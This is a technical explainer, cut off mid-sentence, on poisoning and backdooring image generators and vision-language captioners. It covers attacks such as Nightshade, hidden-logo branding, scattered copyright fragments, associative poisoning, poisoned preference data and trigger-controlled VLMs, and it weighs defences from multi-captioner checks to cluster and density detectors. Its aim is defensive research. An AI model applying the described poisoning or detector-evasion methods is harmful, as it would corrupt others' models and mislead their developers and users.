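The choice of encoder matters a lot. When Malik and colleagues trained a captioner with an ordinary CLIP encoder on altered images, its score on clean images fell to 54.8 and it still failed under attack. They also found that adding random noise before captioning helped ordinary LLaVA even when the attacker knew about the noise, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

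These three studies measured captions but did not train an image generator on the results, so how much each defence would reduce poisoning can still only be inferred.

### Getting a second opinion

Using several captioners seems an obvious answer, and Nvidia already did so to improve quality in its SANA model. Each VLM writes a candidate caption, and the pipeline picks one at random, with a preference for those that have high CLIP scores. The AMP researchers copied this arrangement with their three captioners and ran the adaptive attack:

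| How the pipeline picks a caption | False captions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest CLIP score | 99% | 84% |
| With the most randomness | 38% | 60% |

Always taking the best-scoring caption failed badly because the attacker had tuned the image to give the false caption a high score. The pipeline often discarded two accurate captions as a result. When selection was most random, close to one in three captions was false, about what one would expect if the attack worked on only one of the three captioners.

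It makes more sense to look for disagreement between captioners. If one writes "cat" and another writes "statue", the team can set the image aside. The AMP researchers didn't test this rule, but their results suggest how often poisoned images might get past it. The images that worked best against captioners they weren't optimised for misled LLaVA 73% of the time and CogVLM 19%, so at most 19% could have misled both. This limit would not apply to an attacker who knew both models and optimised images against both.

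The captioners should come from different families and, in particular, have different image encoders. Two VLMs with different names may share an encoder, which makes them likely to make the same mistake. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) shows one way to compare families, though it studies caption quality rather than poisoning. It extracts the separate claims from captions written by a Qwen model, then has both a larger Qwen model and a Gemma model judge captions against the image.

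Adding a captioner from a second model family also gives some protection if the first has a backdoor. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a poisoned VLM that writes whatever caption the attacker encodes in a barely visible trigger in the image. The attacker can choose new captions without retraining the model. An independent captioner without the backdoor would probably describe the picture normally, and the mismatch between the two captions would reveal the attack.

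The old web caption can serve as a check on the new one. If the alt text is "marble statue in the park" and the new caption is "a cat on the grass", something is wrong. An attacker with his own site can change the alt text to "cat", but then anyone who looks at the page can see that it is false. Someone who has bought an expired domain can't change the alt text.

Comparing the web caption with the machine-written one will raise many false alarms. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset that keeps the web caption beside captions from four VLMs, notes that web captions sometimes miss the image content entirely. A conflict justifies running a second captioner but not discarding the image. The AMP experiments didn't include this comparison either.

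They also did not test a private scoring model. The adaptive attack evaded the alignment filter because the attacker knew how it computed scores, so a team might keep its scoring model secret. But the attack on unfamiliar captioners used eight encoders, including all four of OpenAI's CLIP models, and got 87% of its poison past the filter. A secret copy of a public CLIP model, even with a little extra training, would probably be just as weak. CogVLM's resistance suggests that a model trained separately on different data has a better chance, but few teams can afford to build one.

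## Poisons whose captions are true

Suppose Biscuit's photograph enters the training set with the caption "a small brown terrier on wet sand". The caption is accurate, so the pair gets a good alignment score and a second captioner's description matches the first. The pair could still be poison, because a model learns from the whole picture, including pixel changes too faint for a person to see, objects the caption leaves out, and patterns the picture shares with thousands of others.

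### Dogs that teach a model to draw cats

Nightshade alters images only faintly. Shan and colleagues noticed that the effects of unpoisoned training pairs partly cancel out. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so they push the model's weights in inconsistent directions. An attacker should need fewer samples if they all push the weights in the same direction.

To turn "dog" into "cat", the Nightshade program picks real dog photographs with captions that are clearly about dogs. It also has an image generator draw typical cats. It then slightly alters each dog photograph $x$ until a generator's image encoder $F$ represents it much like one of the cats, $x^a$. In symbols, it looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

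$$\|F(x + \delta) - F(x^a)\|^2$$

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. A person sees a dog and a caption about a dog, but the model in training gets features close to a cat's together with the word "dog". The attack on captioners uses the same trick on a different encoder, so that the caption comes out false.

About 100 of these images were enough for a successful attack, less than a fifth of the number needed with plain mislabelled pairs. With 50 images, the success rate was 70% to 80%. Even when a model poisoned with 50 images drew the right object, raters found only 20% of those pictures usable. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the target model. When the team prepared 200 images with one generator and used them against another, the success rate was at least 72%.

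Rewording the prompt doesn't get around the attack. On SDXL, 100 poison samples gave a success rate of 85% on the poisoned concept, 76% on its closest neighbours (such as "puppy" for "dog") and 5% on distant concepts, which is within the error rate of a clean model. The attack also still worked 84% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2 after the model was poisoned with 500 samples and then trained on 200,000 more clean pairs.

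As with the mislabelled pairs, most of these tests used a small update of 100,000 clean pairs, in which 100 poison samples would equal the number of clean pairs for "dog". The same caution applies to the paper's most dramatic result. After attacks on 250 concepts at once, SDXL got worse at everything, and its average alignment score fell from 0.33 to 0.24, below that of a generator from 2017. But at 100 samples per concept, those attacks used 25,000 poison samples, a fifth of the data in that update.

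### Logos that no caption mentions

Poison can also be plainly visible in the images. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then drew the toy unasked, even when the prompt was "a cozy campfire scene".

They used this effect to advertise. Their program finds a spot where a logo would look natural, such as the front of a backpack, and paints it there in the style of the picture. The original caption stays as it was. In one version of the attack, the logo appears on all kinds of pictures. In two others, the attacker ties it to a trigger, either by adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images or by putting the logo only on backpacks. The table gives the share of SDXL's pictures that contained the logo after fine-tuning:

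| Share of training images with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not reported | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without a trigger, the attacker has to control a large part of the data. That is realistic for someone who uploads a fine-tuning set for others to download, but not for someone who plants images in a web crawl. With a trigger, 5% of a 3,000-image set, the size used in the main experiments, would be 150 images.

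The logo changed the alignment score by only 0.008 on average. Human reviewers rejected few of the poisoned pictures, although they knew that some might have been manipulated. GPT-4o rejected slightly more, but it wrongly rejected almost as many of the originals. The team had favoured busy scenes and left out pictures in which the logo looked out of place, as a real attacker would.

Recaptioning might weaken the attack. If the new caption were "a backpack with a red bird logo", the model could learn to connect the logo with those words instead of drawing it unprompted. This depends on a captioner that describes small logos, and on using its longest captions.

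Jang and colleagues had more success when they showed GPT-4o several images at once and asked about the set. It could then spot the repeated logo, and after finding it in one image, it kept finding it in later ones. They considered this too expensive to use widely and left cheaper methods for future work. A team worried about a particular brand could instead run a logo detector with a reference picture, which is how the researchers measured their own success, but this would miss any logo that nobody thought to look for.

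The logo can also spread from one model to another. When the researchers fine-tuned a clean model on pictures from a poisoned one, the fine-tuned model also produced pictures with the logo. This is a good reason to record which model made each synthetic image in a dataset.

### Pictures that are harmless one at a time

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that spreads the parts of a copyrighted picture over many images with accurate captions. The attack program remakes any poison image that comes too close to the original, which makes the attack hard to catch with a copy detector, a network that scores how closely one image reproduces another. The paper treats a score above 0.5 as infringement.

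In a test on Pokémon pictures, the poison image closest to the target had an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for the closest clean image. A cut-off strict enough to catch the poison would therefore flag clean images first. The poison also blended in with the clean data in a two-dimensional plot, although such plots discard most of the detail in an embedding.

Removing part of the poison does help. With 10,000 clean images in the fine-tuning set, the researchers varied how many poison samples got through:

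| Poison samples that got through | Outputs that copied the target |
|---|---|
| 118 | 15.67% |
| 59 | 6.87% |
| 36 | 3.73% |
| 6 | 0% |

A low infringement rate is less reassuring here than a low success rate in other attacks, because the attacker wants evidence for a lawsuit and can run a prompt of his choice as often as he likes. At 1.13%, the rate with 60,000 clean images, he would get an infringing picture about once in 88 tries.

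Better models may be easier to attack because they are better at combining several elements in one picture. At a 10% poisoning rate, the share of copied outputs rose from 18.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 47.6% on version 1.4. It was slightly lower, at 45.5%, on version 1.5, the newest model in the comparison.

The paper suggests planting the pairs on expired domains. A hash check would stop this, but not an attacker who posted the pairs on a new site before a crawl.

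### Changing which things appear together

An attacker can also change a pattern in the data without adding any unusual pictures. Suppose a dataset has 100 portraits. Half of the people wear glasses, and half of the portraits are outdoors. The attacker replaces 20 indoor portraits of people with glasses with outdoor ones, and 20 outdoor portraits of people without glasses with indoor ones:

| | Before | After |
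|---|---|---|
| Glasses, outdoors | 25 | 45 |
| Glasses, indoors | 25 | 5 |
| No glasses, outdoors | 25 | 5 |
| No glasses, indoors | 25 | 45 |

There are still 50 people with glasses and 50 outdoor portraits, so a count of either feature shows no change. But a model trained on the new set will learn that people who wear glasses are usually outdoors. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) calls this associative poisoning. In general, the attacker raises the shares of items with both features and with neither by $\varepsilon$ each, and lowers the two shares with only one feature by $\varepsilon$ each. These changes cancel out, so the total for each feature stays the same.

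They tested the attack on two image generators, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. In one test on photographs of celebrities, they linked lipstick with a slightly open mouth. The correlation between the two features in the generated faces rose from 0.13 to 0.48 for one generator and from 0.02 to 0.20 for the other, a diffusion model. The frequency of each feature and overall image quality hardly changed.

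This is fairly weak evidence about text-to-image models, because the generators took no captions and produced pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. The attacks also needed a large share of the training data. In one, which linked high cheekbones with being male, the attacker replaced 58% of the training set. In a test that varied the attacker's share, the effect became statistically significant only above 10%. If the same threshold applied within a single concept, distorting "alien" in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 7,200 pictures, roughly five times the estimate for Nightshade.

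Detecting the change requires counts for pairs of features, not just single ones. Mohus and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, but it seems feasible for words in captions. Ten thousand words form about 50 million pairs, and a table of that size fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Knowing what the counts would have been without the attack is harder. And if the captions don't mention glasses, the table won't reveal anything about them.

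### What general checks miss

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade, with 300 poison samples per concept. They assumed that the developer knew how the attack worked and had access to the model it used.

One check removes the pairs with the highest training loss, because poison should be hard for a clean model to predict. Another removes pairs with low alignment scores. A third computes each pair's gradient, which describes how the pair would change the model's weights, and uses a one-class support vector machine to find gradients unlike the rest. The team also tried replacing every caption with one from the captioning model BLIP.

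| Defence | Recall | FPR | Precision | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | 10% | 73% | Under 5% |
| Low alignment score | 47% | 10% | 63% | Under 4% |
| Unusual gradient | Under 32% | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| New captions from BLIP | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Under 6% |

High loss is a poor sign of poison because unusual but clean pairs have it too. The alignment score also does badly. Shan and colleagues think this is because alignment models learn to match pictures with text, and so respond mostly to a picture's overall content. A generator's encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it responds more to the fine detail that Nightshade alters. BLIP has much the same weakness. Given a poisoned picture of a dog, it often writes a caption about a dog, so the new pair is as harmful as the old one.

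A filter with 47% recall removes only 141 of the 300 poison samples. The remaining 159 are more than the roughly 100 that an attack needs. Reducing the number to 50 would require 83% recall, and 50 samples still gave a success rate of at least 70%. The attacker can also plant more samples, and at 47% recall he needs about 566 for 300 to survive.

As with the mislabelled pairs, precision would be much lower in real use. In an update with 300 poison samples and 100,000 clean pairs, either filter would remove 141 poison samples and 10,000 clean pairs, a precision of 1.4%.

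### Counting how often a concept appears

Nightshade samples for "dog" all have captions about dogs, so a team could look for concepts that suddenly become more common. To measure how much concept frequencies vary without an attack, Shan and colleagues compared two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19.2% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poison samples to the million-pair training set changed the attacked concept's frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of concepts. An alarm set at 30% would therefore miss most of these attacks and flag about a fifth of concepts when there was no attack.

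The counts of rare words vary a lot by chance. If a word appears $n$ times in an average sample, its counts in two samples typically differ by about $\sqrt{2n}$. For a word that appears 20 times, that is about 6.3, or 32%.

Counts for common words vary much less in percentage terms, but a flat 30% alarm is not adjusted for this. A concept with 2,260 related pairs, the average in the million-pair training set, has a typical gap of about 67, or 3%. An extra 300 pairs would raise the count by 13%, which is below the alarm threshold but more than four times the typical gap. An alarm with a threshold based on each concept's size should therefore do better in this idealised test than the paper suggests.

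In real crawls, the mixture of concepts changes with the news, fashions and the countries the crawler covers, and a single website can add hundreds of similar captions at once. A popular film about dragons could therefore set off the same alarm as an attack on "dragon". Some attacks also don't change the counts. For example, an artist who replaces pictures already on her site with Nightshade versions adds no new image-caption pairs.

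### Learning to recognise a known tool

The checks above look for side effects of the poison. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to recognise the pixel changes themselves. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could make as many poisoned examples as they needed. Their method detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean images in the test.

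Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from it, suppresses the content of the picture and outputs an estimate of the hidden changes.
2. The program computes the entropy of this estimate, which measures how much information it contains. A clean picture should give a nearly blank estimate, so a high value means that someone has altered the picture.
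3. To clean the picture, the program subtracts the estimate from it.

They also studied why this works, using nine pictures in four versions each: clean, with Nightshade, with Glaze (a related tool that protects an artist's style) and with both. The changes formed regular patterns that followed the content of the picture, and using both tools on one picture made the changes easier to detect. The sample is small, but the finding fits the detection rate. The results may also matter for methods that look for clusters, because the network still grouped the pictures mainly by content, and the altered versions formed only small subgroups.

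A detector can therefore learn to recognise the changes a free tool makes, since anyone can use the tool to produce training examples. It is much less clear whether LightShed would detect a method it had not been trained on. Foerster and colleagues report that it generalises across techniques, and that a single model can recognise poisoned images from several tools. But the University of Cambridge announcement describes the first step as checking for "known poisoning techniques". If an attacker writes a program and keeps it private, a defender has no examples of its output to train on. Someone who has read about LightShed could also try to make the changes less regular, and Martin and colleagues suggest studying designs of that kind.

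A false positive rate of zero in a test also doesn't guarantee zero in use. If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, it would wrongly remove 390,000 clean images from a set the size of *Mage-Flow*'s filtered one, which has 1.3 billion. Losing that many would hardly matter for most concepts, but the mistakes might fall mainly on one style of art.

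A team that wants this kind of detector may have to build it. According to the LightShed project page, the researchers share their code only on request and for research. Nightshade averaged 94 seconds per image on its developers' graphics card, so making 10,000 examples would take one such card about 11 days. The team would probably need new examples whenever a tool changed.

LightShed wouldn't help with hidden logos or with the scattered parts of a copyrighted picture, because those attacks don't use the kind of faint pixel patterns it detects. Both attacks use image generators to paint part of each picture, so a detector for AI-made images might flag them, but it would also flag harmless AI-made images. Jang and colleagues, for example, hid their logos in a set of Midjourney pictures, which were already AI-made.

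### Discarding or cleaning an artist's pictures

Most people who use Glaze and Nightshade are probably artists rather than saboteurs. The two tools have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge announcement. A developer who detects pictures treated with them can either discard the pictures or clean them and train on them anyway.

Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who discards a picture does what the artist asked. If the developer cleans the picture instead, it ends up in the training set, and the developer has no further reason to respect her wishes.

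The LightShed team presents its work as a warning. Foerster said that artists who use Nightshade are "still at risk", and the team hopes to help develop stronger tools. Artists are arguably better off knowing this than relying on protection that a developer could secretly remove. But the published method also gives developers a good idea of how to remove the protection, even without the code.

For a training pipeline, discarding a detected picture is nearly always better than cleaning it. A detector can't distinguish a Nightshade picture from an artist who refused consent from one from someone who wanted to damage the model, and neither belongs in the training set. The main exception is a picture the developer has permission to use, for instance because the artist licensed her portfolio and sent the protected versions by mistake. Even then, asking her for the original files is safer, because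 a cleaned picture is only an estimate of the original and may still contain some of the poison.

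## Finding groups of poisoned items in feature space

A team with no examples of an attack can't train a detector like LightShed, but it can still look for traits that many poison samples share. An attack needs dozens or hundreds of samples that teach the model the same thing, and these samples often have similar embeddings.

Plain dirty-label poison is the easiest kind to find. If an attacker plants 300 photographs of cats with captions about dogs, the images captioned "dog" will include a cluster of cats that any good image encoder will reveal.

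Backdoor triggers are harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds a small chequered square to 150 unrelated pictures of buses, beaches, kitchens and so on, and captions them all "banana". An ordinary encoder places these pictures far apart because their contents differ, but a model trained on the poisoned data tends to place them together. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The model may learn such a strong signal for the square that it outweighs everything else in the picture. It may also learn the square as a shortcut unrelated to bananas, and so represent these pictures differently from real bananas.

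### The procedure

1. Choose an encoder. An off-the-shelf one can find mislabelled images, but to find triggers the team usually has to train a model on the suspect data and use that model's embeddings.
2. Embed a batch, such as everything from one crawl.
3. Split the batch by concept, using the captions the model will train on, or by source. A clump of cats stands out among 2,000 images captioned "dog", but not among a billion images that include millions of cats.
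4. Compare each group with a trusted reference, such as images of the same concept from an older, well-checked dataset.
5. Score each item by how far it departs from the rest.
6. Look at the highest-scoring items together with their provenance records.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and local-density detection all work without a trusted reference. They treat most of the suspect data as normal, which makes sense only if most of it is clean.

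### Activation clustering

Researchers introduced activation clustering in 2018 for image classifiers. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records each image's activations in the layer just before the final prediction. For each class, the k-means algorithm then divides the images into two groups based on these activations. It picks two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The defender treats the smaller group as suspect.

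K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the team also has to test whether the gap between them is real. One measure is the silhouette score. If an item's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Qi and colleagues measured the separation between poisoned and clean images for six published attacks, and the average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.47.

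### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, also from 2018, give each item a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let $f_i$ be the features of item $i$ in a class and $\mu$ their mean. The method subtracts the mean, finds the direction $v$ in which the centred features spread out most (the top singular vector), and computes

$$\tau_i = \big((f_i - \mu) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

A group of poison samples off to one side stretches the data in its own direction, so its members should score highly. Here are six items captioned "dog", with only two features each:

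| Item | Features | Minus the mean (3, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean | (0, 2) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| Clean | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Poison | (7, 3) | (4, 1) | 16 |
| Poison | (7, 1) | (4, −1) | 16 |

The squares in the third column add up to 50 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the cross terms cancel, so $v = (1, 0)$. Each score is therefore the square of the horizontal value. Removing the two highest-scoring items removes both poison samples.

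The method fails when honest variation is larger than the effect of the poison. Suppose that the horizontal feature measures how close the camera was to the dog, which varies a lot, and that the poison differs only vertically:

| Item | Features | Spectral score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−6, −2) | 36 | 1 |
| Clean | (−2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Clean | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Clean | (6, −2) | 36 | 1 |
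| Poison | (−1, 2) | 1 | 9 |
| Poison | (1, 2) | 1 | 9 |

The direction of greatest spread is again horizontal, so the poison gets the lowest scores and the method would discard two honest photographs.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, from 2021, rescales the features before looking for poisoned items. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with robust statistics, which limit how far a minority of items can shift the result. It then stretches or shrinks the features so that clean data would spread equally in every direction. Any direction that still has an unusually large spread is suspicious.

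In the example, suppose the robust estimates match the four clean items exactly. Their mean is (0, −1), with a standard deviation of about 4.5 horizontally and 1 vertically. After division by these numbers, the greatest spread is vertical. The poison samples are 3 units from the clean mean in that direction and the clean items are 1 unit from it, which gives the scores in the last column. (The full method combines several directions.)

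Qi and colleagues tested all three methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 150 poison samples. The figures are recall, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 0.0% | 63.5% | 100.0% |
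| Visible trigger, different for each image | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Patch that works only on certain classes | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% |

Activation clustering's results near 33% probably mean that it found nearly all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two. SPECTRE discarded 0.2% of the clean images in these tests, while spectral signatures discarded over 4%. On data with no poison, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images.

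Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, got much worse results on the same dataset. After they poisoned 1.5% of the images with a simple trigger, a classifier correctly labelled only 19.9% of test images containing the trigger. Filtering with SPECTRE raised this to 20.2% and spectral signatures to 31.0%, while activation clustering made no difference. The amount of poison may explain part of the gap, since 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is 750 images, five times as many as in the other test. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* notes that SPECTRE assumes a poison share below 1%. A team should therefore test these methods with planted poison in its own pipeline before relying on them.

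### Captions are not class labels

All three methods examine one class at a time, but captions don't sort images into classes. An image captioned "Our dog Biscuit at the beach" could belong with dogs, beaches or holidays. A team could group images by the nouns in their captions and let each image belong to several groups, but the published results don't show how well this works.

Rare concepts are a particular problem because they have few images. An embedding of 512 numbers has a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, and 200 images are too few to estimate them reliably. The team would first have to compress the embeddings to a few dozen numbers, which could remove the signal it is looking for.

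### Local density in CLIP training data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection method that does not use classes. The researchers train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset, draw random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs, and measure how crowded the space is around each image's embedding.

Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from item $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$ in the main tests. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of the item's $k$ neighbours, $N_k(q)$:

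$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and an item's second-nearest neighbour is 6 units away. If its two nearest neighbours are 2 and 3 units from their own second-nearest neighbours, the item's score is $(6/2 + 6/3)/2 = 2.5$. An item in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Using a ratio helps avoid flagging clean pictures of unusual subjects, because their neighbours are often in sparse regions too.

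Random batches work because poison is rare. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poison samples on average. A poison sample's neighbours in the batch are therefore nearly all clean, and the trigger has moved it far from them.

The main tests used the 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that were still available. Huang and colleagues poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of them. The table shows the false positive rate when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the poison. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two designs for CLIP's image encoder, and "plain distance" means using $d_k(q)$ alone.

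| Attack | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B/16, SLOF | ViT-B/16, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequered patch | 0.25% | 22.91% | 6.23% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 0.27% | 12.77% | 1.23% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.03% | 62.72% | 0.07% |
| One picture with many false captions | 0.06% | 5.72% | 6.10% |
| Several triggers and targets | 4.36% | 56.07% | 68.86% |
| Patch on images with true captions | 11.23% | 79.08% | 84.17% |

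Detection was much better with ResNet-50 than with the newer ViT. A team can use a ResNet-50 CLIP to clean the data and then train any model it likes on the rest. Poison with true captions was harder to find with both encoders, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time against the ViT model.

Even the best results give low precision. The chequered patch was on about 230 images. Catching 95% of them at a false positive rate of 0.25% would also flag about 5,750 clean pairs, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

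Huang and colleagues also scored the data with a refinement of SLOF that adjusts for how many dimensions the data locally fills, removed the highest-scoring 10%, and trained new models on the rest. Attack success fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, to 9.6% for the photo-filter attack, and to 15% for the attack that used several triggers with several targets. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point. This is reassuring about common objects but is little evidence about rare concepts, which may have lost more than their share of clean pairs.

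The method still worked with 5% of the data poisoned. At 10%, with about 205 poison samples in each batch, the area under the curve (AUC) fell to 63%. AUC is the chance that a random poison sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256 brought the AUC back above 99%.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, or one card-hour, but training the CLIP model took about 100 card-hours. If both times grow in proportion to the data, 1.3 billion pairs would take roughly 57,000 card-hours for training and then 570 for scoring.

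### A birthday cake in a public dataset

Huang and colleagues then ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing images. A strict hash check would have removed any placeholder that replaced an image after indexing.

They also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These made up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share that was enough for the patch attack. To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image with that caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet photographs, it worked 92% of the time on their own CLIP model. A separately recovered pattern worked 99% of the time on a public model trained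 on CC12M, a larger dataset.

This kind of search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model even when the model has no backdoor. As a check, the team ran it twice with a caption about a great white shark, and the patterns it found worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise. Still, the cake result is good evidence that a repeated stock image can act like a backdoor without anyone intending harm.

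### Training a detector on ImageBind embeddings

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* describes the Poisoned Data Detector, a 2026 method that learns from examples instead of looking for groups. It uses ImageBind, a network that represents images, text, sound and other data in one feature space. The researchers altered 500 photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to make pixel changes that fool a classifier. They then trained four simple classifiers to tell the embeddings of altered photographs from those of ordinary ones.

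The best of these, a support vector machine, classified every held-out photograph correctly, even when trained on only 100 images. It also did best on two collections of face photographs altered in the same way.

The researchers tested the detector on attack types it had not trained on, with 100 images for each. It did well on the fast gradient sign method but less well on the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. The good result is weak evidence that the detector can handle unfamiliar attacks, because it had trained on PGD, which is essentially the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps. The pixel changes were also large, with a limit of 0.1, or about 26 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, compared with 8 out of 255 for Shadowcast.

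None of the test images contained a backdoor trigger or came with a false caption. The detector might help find pictures with altered pixels, but there is no evidence yet that it finds backdoor triggers or false captions. The researchers plan to combine several detectors to cover more attacks.

### Poison that blends in

Qi and colleagues designed attacks to defeat methods that look for separate clusters. Some of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

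One version of the attack used an overlaid picture and the other used patches. SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poisoned items in the first and none in the second. Spectral signatures found 13.3% and 10.0%, and activation clustering found none in either. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time.

The overlay attack designed to blend in was less effective than the ordinary version, succeeding 76.5% of the time before any filtering, compared with 89%. SPECTRE's recall rose to 67% when the correctly labelled images were left out. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of poison samples grew to around 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

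In a web dataset, the correctly labelled images would be pictures with the trigger and true captions, so a caption check would keep them. Huang and colleagues tested their density method against an attacker who knew about it and controlled the training. The attacker tried to lower the outlier scores directly, but this made the poison easier to find. They didn't test mixing in triggered images with true captions, so we don't know how well the method would resist that.

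The evidence on preference data is worse for the defender. Many developers finish training an image generator by showing people two pictures for the same prompt and teaching the model to produce the kind they prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on this stage. The attacker submits a good picture, for example of fruit, with faint pixel changes that give it the features of a strawberry picture, and pairs it with a worse picture so that people honestly choose the poisoned one. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5's fruit pictures that contained strawberries rose from 6% to 97% under one common training method.

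Duan and colleagues tried two general outlier detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item is from the mean after allowing for the normal spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to leave an item on its own, which should be fewer for an outlier. They applied each detector to the embedding of the preferred picture and to the difference between the two pictures' embeddings:

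| Detector | Features | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Preferred picture | 80.8% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest | Preferred picture | 41.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Difference | 52.9% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest | Difference | 38.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Isolation Forest did worse than guessing, so the poison looked more typical than the clean data. Mahalanobis distance did best, but its score may overstate how well it detects poison. The poison came from one image generator and the clean pictures from 18 others, so it may have partly detected the generator. Two other detectors, based on a clean reward model, which predicts people's preferences, found at most 8.6% of the poison at a 5% false positive rate.

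They left out spectral signatures and SPECTRE because those methods assume that poisoned samples are mislabelled. That reason isn't entirely convincing, since SPECTRE found every correctly labelled poisoned sample in one of Qi and colleagues' tests. However, those samples had a visible patch, and BadReward has no shared patch for a model to learn.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

Someone planting a backdoor might produce the same data as a dog blogger who posts 200 photographs of the same terrier in the same red collar, all captioned "Biscuit". The photographs form a tight cluster, come from one source, and train a model to connect a red collar with a name.

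Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable because, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to answer "cat". They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted, in which adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", whatever else was in the picture. There is no principled basis for a detector to flag the hats but not the tennis balls.

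Every working defence must therefore rely on an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Cluster methods assume that poison separates from clean data in feature space, but Qi and colleagues' attacks prevent this separation. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poison doesn't help the model with clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on items with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ other items with that feature. The output here is how strongly the model favours an item's given label. The feature's strength is

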